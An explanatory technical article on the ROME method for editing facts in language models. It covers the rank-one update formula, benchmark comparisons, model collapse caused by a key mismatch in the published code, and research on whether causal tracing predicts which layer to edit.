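### An MLP layer as a memory

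In GPT-2 XL, the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W_{proj}$, has a column of 1,600 numbers for each of the layer's 6,400 neurons. With $k_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ for its column, the product is

$$W_{proj}\,k = \sum_{i=1}^{6400} k_i\,w_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that this is almost the formula of an earlier type of network with an explicit memory. It proposes that each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and that the neuron's column represents the tokens likely to follow those patterns. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes these layers in much the same way.

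Meng and colleagues treat all 6,400 activations as one key and the whole output as one value. A matrix $W$ stores a set of key-value pairs $(k_j, v_j)$ if $Wk_j \approx v_j$ for each pair. This is called a linear associative memory, and the idea dates from 1972. The matrix could return every value exactly if all the keys were perpendicular, but a space of 6,400 dimensions has room for only 6,400 perpendicular keys, and ordinary text produces far more keys than that. The keys therefore overlap, and inserting a new pair disturbs the values stored under other keys.

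*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) had already used this view to change the rules that image generators follow. Finding the new weights for the generators' convolutional layers required optimisation, but Meng and colleagues could derive a formula for the new weights of the matrix in an MLP layer.

ROME computes a key for the subject, finds a value that carries the new fact, and then inserts the pair into the matrix. Only the search for the value uses gradient descent.

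### Step 1: averaging the key

ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject, in the layer that causal tracing pointed to. The key varies with the preceding words, so Meng and colleagues place random prefixes $x_j$ before the subject $s$ and average the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates the prefixes itself. The paper's main text mentions 50 of them, 2 to 10 tokens long, while the appendix gives ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. The exact number seems to matter little, since 20 and 60 prefixes gave the same overall score on CounterFact (89.2). With no prefixes, the score was 86.1.

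### Step 2: finding the value by gradient descent

The value must make the model give the new object. Meng and colleagues put an adjustable vector $z$ in place of the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token, keep all weights fixed, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

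Here $p_z$ denotes the model's predictions with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new object, $p$ is the prompt and $p'$ is "Space Needle is a". The $z$ with the lowest loss becomes the value $v_*$.

The first term makes "Paris" the likely answer. Averaging it over the prefixes discourages vectors that work only when the prompt comes at the start of a text. The second term discourages vectors that make "Paris" likely by changing what kind of thing the model treats the Space Needle as, for instance by making the model treat it as a French person.

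The search adjusts 1,600 numbers and takes at most 20 steps. It stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new object when the second term is zero. The ROME paper sets the weight $\lambda$ to 100, but the MEMIT paper lists 0.0625 as the default for GPT-J. These values weight the second term very differently, so anyone repeating the experiments needs to know which one the code uses.

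Even with this term, an edit sometimes changes what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. The term constrains only the model's predictions after one short prompt, so a vector can satisfy it and still distort what the model writes about the subject after other prompts. GPT-J generally preserved the subject's nature better, and Meng and colleagues suggest this may be because it is larger.

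### Step 3: inserting the pair

Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and the columns of $V$ their values. The aim is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and returns the new value exactly:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

If the original matrix $W$ is already the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies $W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, changes this to $\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $V$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, the result is

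$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The second equation follows from requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The assumption that $W$ is the best fit holds if we take $V$ to be the layer's current outputs, $V = WK$, even though $W$ was not trained to fit such pairs. $W$ then fits perfectly, and the formula gives the edit that changes those outputs least.

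The change is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so its rank is one. In GPT-2 XL, it can alter all 10.24 million entries of the matrix, although the two vectors contain only 8,000 numbers in total.

Here is the calculation with two dimensions. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

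This $C$ would result if the key $(1,0)$ had occurred twice and $(0,1)$ once. The layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for the new key, so the value is off by $(2,0)$. Multiplying the key by $C^{-1}$ gives $(0.5, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. Therefore $\Lambda = (1.33, 0)$, and the change to $W$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.33\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.67&1.33\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

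The new matrix has rows $(1.67, 1.33)$ and $(0, 1)$. It maps the key $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, as required. The table shows the effect on the other keys, and what the effect would have been if $C$ were the identity matrix, which ignores how often each key occurs.

| Key | Output before | Output after the edit | Output if $C$ were the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, the new key | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
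| $(1,0)$, frequent | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.67, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| $(0,1)$, less frequent | $(0, 1)$ | $(1.33, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

The output for the frequent key changes by 0.67 instead of 1, while the output for the less frequent key changes more. The sum of the squared changes, with the frequent key counted twice, is 2.67, compared with 3 for the identity matrix.

For any other key $q$, the output changes by

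$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The more a key overlaps with the edited one, the more the layer's output for it changes, so facts about similar subjects are the most likely to be damaged. The formula also implies that the layer's output at the subject's name changes in the same way whatever the user asks about the subject. The later layers therefore have to produce a new answer from this output when the question is about location, but not when it is about height.

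Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ once for each layer, from 100,000 keys that the model computes on Wikipedia text. They sample from all tokens, not only names, so the formula protects what is common in the text, whether or not it is a fact. The scale of $C$ doesn't matter because it cancels out.

A more recent method confines the new pair to a single neuron. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) picks a rarely active neuron, to avoid overwriting anything the model was using, and writes an association between two randomly chosen frequent tokens into it. One such edit moved the second token from 578th to first among the model's predictions wherever the first token occurred. Elsewhere its rank stayed about the same, and the model's loss on other text rose by a quarter of a percent. However, linking two tokens is easier than changing a fact about a named subject, and the model had no competing association.

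### Editors that learn to predict the change

KE and MEND, the trained editors in the ROME experiments, also start from a gradient, but a separate network learns in advance how to turn it into an edit. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) gave KE's network the question, the old answer and the new answer. The network rescales the gradient of each weight matrix and adds an offset. It learns to make the new answer likely for the question and its paraphrases while keeping predictions for other inputs within a set distance of the original ones. In one example, a model had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After KE's edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded.

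Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, designed MEND for larger models. A gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many for a network to process directly. But for a single token it is the product of two vectors, the layer's input $u$ and the gradient $\delta$ with respect to the layer's output. MEND's networks convert these into new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edit is

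$$\hat W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

ROME's update has the same form, except that Meng and colleagues calculate the two vectors for each edit instead of training a network to predict them. When $C$ is the identity, ROME's row vector is the key, as in an ordinary gradient step for one token. The formula scales the change so that the edited matrix maps the key exactly to the new value.

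Once trained, the hypernetworks make each edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with about two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL, but training them takes hours or days.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested the editors on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. They did not test KE on GPT-J.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
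|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| | KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| | KE trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| | MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
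| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Nearly every editor changes the answer to the original prompt. It is harder to change the answers to paraphrases without also changing the answers for other subjects. Fine-tuning spreads the new object to similar subjects. Constrained fine-tuning protects them but fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on both paraphrases and other subjects. It also did well on smaller models, scoring 87.4 overall on GPT-2 Medium and 88.2 on GPT-2 Large, compared with 68.0 and 71.2 for constrained fine-tuning.

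KE and MEND did worse overall after training on CounterFact, because their edits generalised to almost everything. This is probably because both learn to preserve predictions on other inputs, which MEND picks at random. These inputs rarely resemble the edited subject, so training does little to discourage damage to similar subjects. On zsRE, KE and MEND handled paraphrases better than ROME when trained on that dataset.

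The comparison with fine-tuning is useful because both methods change one matrix of the same kind. But they edit different layers, and fine-tuning's loss covers only the new object, while ROME's also preserves the subject's nature. Meng and colleagues searched for the best layers for fine-tuning, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The prefixes cannot explain much of it either, because ROME scored 86.1 without them.

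Meng and colleagues used several methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, then prompted the edited models with other sentences about him and about the physicist Robert Millikan. With ROME, the model credited Curie with the first vaccine and still placed Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, much as it had before the edit. With constrained fine-tuning, it sometimes still described Curie as the discoverer of radium. With KE and MEND, it described Millikan as a medical scientist.

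### Human judgements

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from three versions of GPT-2 XL: the unedited model, one edited with ROME and one edited with constrained fine-tuning. For 50 false facts, they ranked the texts 150 times by consistency with the inserted fact and 150 times by fluency. They rated ROME more consistent than constrained fine-tuning 1.8 times as often as the reverse, but they favoured constrained fine-tuning on fluency 1.3 times as often as ROME.

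If there were no ties, these ratios mean ROME won about 64% of the comparisons on consistency and 43% on fluency. With 150 independent judgements, a split like the one on fluency would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the loss of fluency is less certain than the gain in consistency. Meng and colleagues take the loss seriously because the two editors' automatic fluency scores were almost the same (621.9 and 621.4).

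### Facts that work in one direction only

An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues report that the model stores the two statements separately and that changing both takes two edits. This fits how ROME works, because the edit attaches the new value to the key for "Space Needle", and the layer never receives that key when the prompt doesn't contain the name. Paraphrases in CounterFact keep the subject's name, so the paraphrase score doesn't measure whether an edit also works in reverse. Researchers have since developed tests that go beyond paraphrase.

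### Invented details

After a successful edit, the model also generates new claims related to the inserted fact. When an edit changed Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, GPT-2 XL generated text giving him a degree from the University of Frankfurt and a doctorate in philosophy from Tübingen. Some of these claims are reasonable inferences, as when a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica, but others have no basis in the edit or in reality.

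The tests can reward this behaviour. One edit made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player. GPT-2 XL then wrote that he lacked a good fastball and called him the first African-American in the big leagues. All three volunteers who read the text judged it the most consistent and most fluent of the three texts. They were judging whether it suited a world in which Hossa plays baseball, and invented details can make it more convincing.

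GPT-2 XL also invents things without an edit, so ROME is not the only cause. Another edit made Ivan Gudelj an outfielder, but when prompted about him, the unedited model generated text that placed him among the superheroes of the Justice League. Someone can, however, use an edit to direct this tendency towards a false fact of their choice, and Meng and colleagues warn that such methods could be used to add misinformation to a model.

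The loss also specifies only the target word, not which of its meanings is intended. In one edit, the new fact was that the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", a kind of music. After the edit, GPT-J wrote that he had long been grazing livestock in pastoral meadows.

### Single edits that wreck the model

In 2024, several groups found that a single ROME edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) inserted the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, which then produced only meaningless text. They then applied each CounterFact edit separately to three models and measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

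They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. Of the 21,919 edits, 77 caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b. The worst edit to GPT-J raised the model's perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 52% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, and from 61% to zero on predicting the last word of a passage.

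The earlier tests missed these cases partly because they make up only 0.35% of the edits in GPT-2 XL, too few to noticeably affect an average over thousands of records. Checks on individual edits can also miss them. After an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Apple's Motion software, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of about 6,300 but still passed a specificity check on unrelated questions. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, the model failed the same check although its perplexity was normal.

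### Mismatched keys in the code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the optimisation and found none. They then discovered that the published code does not follow the paper's formula. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. In two places, the code instead uses the plain key $k_o$, which comes from the prompt without a prefix:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W k_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o}$$

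When the same key is used in both places, the denominator is always positive, and it is small only if the key is small as measured using $C$. If the two keys differ, it can be close to zero even when both are large. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

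The two-dimensional example shows how this does damage. Keep the averaged key at $(1,1)$, but let the plain key be $(2,-0.9)$. The denominator is now $0.5 \times 2 - 0.9 = 0.1$ instead of 1.5, and the change to $W$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&10\\9.5&19\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the frequent key $(1,0)$ now moves by $(5, 9.5)$, a distance of 10.7, compared with 0.67 under the correct formula. The faulty formula still guarantees that the plain key returns exactly $(3,1)$, so the layer outputs the intended value on the original prompt, but its outputs for other text are far from what later layers can use.

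For most subjects, the plain and averaged keys are so similar that the error does little harm. In almost all the collapses of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the". The first token can attend only to itself, and its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from the start, so the averaged key is very different from the plain key. This would also explain why Yang and colleagues found no collapses when they applied ROME to GPT-J on zsRE, where prompts typically start with a question word rather than the subject.

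Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b survived the edits that made the other two models collapse because their tokenisers put a special marker before the text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The researchers have not explained the 21 collapses specific to Llama2-7b, in which the subject's name ends with a period, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

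It is still partly unclear why the first token is so unusual. Giving it the position embedding of the second token lowered the average perplexity of collapsed GPT-2 XL models from about 19,900 to 1,400, but hardly helped GPT-J. The first token's activations looked like those of other tokens in the encoder of T5-3B, where it can also attend to later tokens.

### The repair and its limits

The fix is to use the same key everywhere. Gupta and colleagues tested two versions, r-ROME with the averaged key and p-ROME with the plain key. The table gives the overall CounterFact scores for 5,000 separate edits.

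| Version | Key | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Both, mixed | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME | Averaged | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| p-ROME | Plain | 87.2 | 91.4 |

The repair does not raise the score on GPT-2 XL, which is unsurprising because so few edits cause collapse. The gain on GPT-J may be smaller than it looks, because Meng and colleagues obtained 91.5 with the original method, though on a different number of records. In the GPT-2 XL cases that used to collapse, using the averaged key throughout lowered the highest perplexity from about 26,000 with the original code to 71, close to the unedited model's 69.

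These edits no longer collapse the model, but it rarely outputs the new fact. When Yang and colleagues tested the repaired method on the former collapse cases, efficacy was only 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama2-7b. The edit stores the new value under the averaged key, but the test prompt still begins with the subject and so produces the plain key. Putting a random prefix before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, 100% and 91%. Users would have to add such a prefix themselves, and even then only 17% to 33% of these edits carried over to paraphrases.

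If the plain key is used instead, the edit could affect many sentences that start with other words, because the key of a first token varies little with the word. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lie at an average distance of 0.6 from their centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens.

Rare collapses matter more when one model receives many edits. At the rate found for GPT-J, 10,000 randomly chosen CounterFact edits would include about 39, any one of which can wreck the model. This may partly explain why GPT-J scored no better than chance after 10,000 successive edits with ROME. The repair removes the sudden collapses, but Gupta and colleagues still saw performance decline gradually as the number of edits grew.

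## Whether locating a fact shows which layer to edit

ROME writes a new fact into a single layer. Meng and colleagues chose that layer by causal tracing, on the reasonable assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model recalls it. ROME works well at the layers they chose, but it works almost as well at many others, including layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact.

### What causal tracing measures

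Causal tracing compares a clean run on the intact prompt, a corrupted run with noise added to the subject, and a restored run that keeps the noise but puts one clean activation back.

Write $P(o)$, $P_*(o)$ and $P_{*,h}(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, in the corrupted run, and in the run that restores activation $h$. The total effect and the indirect effect are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

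The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring one activation raises it again. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run, 0.001 in the corrupted run and 0.400 after the restoration. The total effect is 0.922 and the indirect effect is 0.399, so restoring this activation recovers 43% of the lost probability.

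Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from them. Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect of restoring MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

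An activation in an early layer could matter because it already contains the answer, or because later MLP layers need it to look the answer up. A follow-up experiment distinguished these by restoring the activation again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers hardly changed. Restoring a low layer therefore works through the MLP layers above it, whereas at higher layers the residual stream already contains what those MLP layers add. Holding attention fixed instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

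Based on this, they proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### The case for editing where the trace peaks

Meng and colleagues tested the proposal by applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, one of the layers where the average trace was strong. They took this match as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

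However, the match is between two averages, and an average trace can identify a good layer to edit even when the traces of individual facts don't help in choosing a layer for each fact. The invented figures below give an example.

| | Trace at layer A | Trace at layer B | Edit success at A | Edit success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Fact 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
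| Fact 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Both averages favour layer A. But anyone who followed the trace of fact 3 would edit layer B and get a worse result.

### The test fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared traces and edits for each fact separately. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. They then used ROME to insert a false object for each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. (They count layers from 1, so the range that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, layers 3 to 8 in the usual numbering, becomes 4 to 9.)

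They expressed both quantities as fractions. The tracing effect at a layer is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so 1 means that the restoration recovered the whole loss. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers together and took the highest value over all tokens. For edit success they used a rewrite score, where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the new object before and after the edit:

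$$S = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the new object's probability from 1% to 90% scores 0.90. This score is stricter than efficacy in CounterFact, which only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one.

Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing showed where to edit, ROME at layer 6 should have done worse on these facts. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was slightly negative ($-0.13$), which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

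Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance on its own, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. They concluded that tracing results are essentially unrelated to edit success.

### Does a ceiling hide the relation?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, the scores vary little, so a low correlation with tracing results is weak evidence by itself.

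Most of the 94.7% comes from the difference between layer 28, where the edit can hardly work, and the eight other layers, where it nearly always does. The scores predicted from the layer alone had a root mean square error of 0.073, while the scores themselves had a standard deviation of about 0.32. These figures fit an average score of roughly 0.98 at the eight layers and close to zero at layer 28, where the edit fails because no later attention layer can carry the edited output from the subject to the end of the prompt. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that the choice between, say, layers 5 and 13 matters much for this score.

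The best checks against the ceiling effect use editing methods and scores with more room to vary. Hase and colleagues repeated the regressions with two such methods, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, and with one such score, the probability of the new object on paraphrased prompts.

| Editor | Score | Variance explained by layer (%) | Added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrite | 94.7 | 0.1 |
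| MEMIT, five layers | Rewrite | 67.7 | 0.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | Rewrite | 75.6 | 0.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | Rewrite | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| ROME | Paraphrase | 27.9 | 2.4 |
| MEMIT, five layers | Paraphrase | 24.6 | 2.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | Paraphrase | 6.1 | 0.2 |

With MEMIT and fine-tuning, the choice of layer leaves 22% to 32% of the variance in rewrite scores unexplained, and tracing accounts for almost none of it, so a ceiling on ROME's scores can't fully explain why tracing predicts so little. For ROME's paraphrase scores, tracing explains another 2.4 points of variance, a small but statistically clear gain. This probably doesn't help in choosing a layer, because facts with stronger traces tended to do somewhat worse at most layers on the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

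Because facts might be spread across every layer, Hase and colleagues also tested 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for these. Measuring the trace only at the subject's last token, where ROME acts, produced no positive correlation at any layer. Setting activations to zero instead of restoring them gave no better predictions. The results were similar on zsRE and in GPT-2 XL.

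The regressions show that the trace of a particular fact adds very little predictive power once the layer is known. The average trace could still be a useful guide to which layer to edit, because the regressions include the layer as a separate predictor and so count any accurate information in the average trace about layers as an effect of the layer.

### Four tasks that resemble tracing more closely

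Tracing restores a true answer when the prompt has been corrupted with noise, while an ordinary edit makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks to test whether this difference explained their result. Their example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain. The ordinary edit, which they call error injection, makes the model answer "Sweden".

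- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give, on the clean prompt, the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of "Spain". They used only the 489 facts whose correct answer had a probability of at least 2%.
- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of "Spain", which is often well below 1 even when the model answers correctly.
- **Fact forcing** makes the model answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject. This has little practical use, but it has the same input and the same goal as tracing.

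The table gives the percentage points of variance in rewrite scores that tracing added to the choice of layer.

| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

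The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to remove it. Only fact forcing with fine-tuning showed a noticeable positive relation, and even there the layer alone explained 63% to 70% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues attribute the relation in the fact-forcing task to the noisy input, by elimination. In the other tasks, neither changing the target answer nor lowering a probability instead of raising it made much difference. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ROME used the same noisy input and gained only 0.3 points.

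### Where information is, where it is stored and where a change works

The dispute involves three claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that an activation contains information about Seattle, which means that restoring the activation, or reading it with a probe, recovers the answer. The second is that a layer stores the fact, which means that its weights supply this information when the model processes the subject's name. The third is that an edit works at a layer, which means only that some change there produces the desired output.

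Causal tracing tests whether an activation carries information about a fact. A restored activation at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so its effect doesn't reveal which weights the information came from. The experiment with fixed MLP outputs gives more direct evidence about storage, but it still concerns activations averaged over many facts. ROME's success shows only that its edit works, possibly through one of the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described.

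Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to store it. An edit at one layer might then override what several others contribute. Suppose five later layers each add 1 unit to the score for "Seattle", and the model outputs the city with the higher score. An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 units to the score for "Paris" puts "Paris" ahead by 3, although the layers that contribute to "Seattle" haven't changed. ROME's search is well suited to finding a vector that does this, because the gradient passes through all the later layers and shows how large the change must be to outweigh them.

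Hase and colleagues find it surprising that layers could be interchangeable, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering layers to show how little some exchanges change a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite it to show how badly arbitrary swaps damage the model. Hase and colleagues left the explanation for future work to test. They still see some use in tracing, since it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

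### How much the trace depends on the method

A trace might also fail to predict edits because it is a poor measurement. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the subject with random noise to replacing it with a similar subject, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but replacement did not produce a prominent one. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

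Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than hide the subject, because the model never saw such inputs in training. In a task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with one of two names, some attention heads copy the right name to the output. On intact prompts, these heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% and 21%. When the names were swapped instead, the heads worked as usual. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss results obtained with noise, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

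Restoring several layers at once can also make a fact look more localised than it is. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Even the importance of the subject's last token varied with the measure. When the subject was replaced, the last token's summed effect was 4.33 times that of the subject's middle tokens if measured by the probability of the answer, but only 1.22 times if measured by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. When noise was used instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference.

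The traced layer also varies with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it was 16, 12 or 20 for different wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location, and it moved from 18 to 14 for the Space Needle. These are only a few examples, but if rewording commonly moves the traced layer by four or more, the trace of a single prompt could hardly predict how well an edit carries over to paraphrases.

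The case against tracing is incomplete because Hase and colleagues tested it with noise and zeroing, both of which can push activations outside their usual range. They did not test replacing the subject with a different one, which might disturb activations less and better predict which layer to edit.

### Choosing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether locating a fact shows which layer to edit depends on how researchers locate it. They distinguish methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that first identify steps in the computation. In their account, some MLP layers look up a property of the subject, and later components extract it and format it as an answer. Causal tracing may favour the later components because they affect the output more directly. Editing those components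 could change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the old fact available to other kinds.

To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then the MLP layers that contribute most to the logit through those components.

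They edited facts about 16 or 64 athletes at a time in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only the selected components. The loss had terms for the new answers, other facts and ordinary text. The traced, lookup and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters.

Editing the lookup layers had an advantage on questions in a new format. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, the model gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup layers than after edits to any other selection. Editing the lookup layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions for CounterFact.

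Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had removed the old facts, retraining on some athletes should not bring back the sports of others. Models edited at the traced components recovered as much as 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Probes could also still read the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits to the traced components. The probe comparison is somewhat circular because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, but the relearning and multiple-choice tests don't have this problem. The relearning test was uninformative on CounterFact, however, because models recovered little regardless of which components had been edited.

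These results agree with those of Hase and colleagues about tracing itself. Edits to traced components often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The results also add a different standard of success, which is whether an edit removes the old answer. Many layers may be good enough for inserting a new answer, but far fewer may meet this standard.

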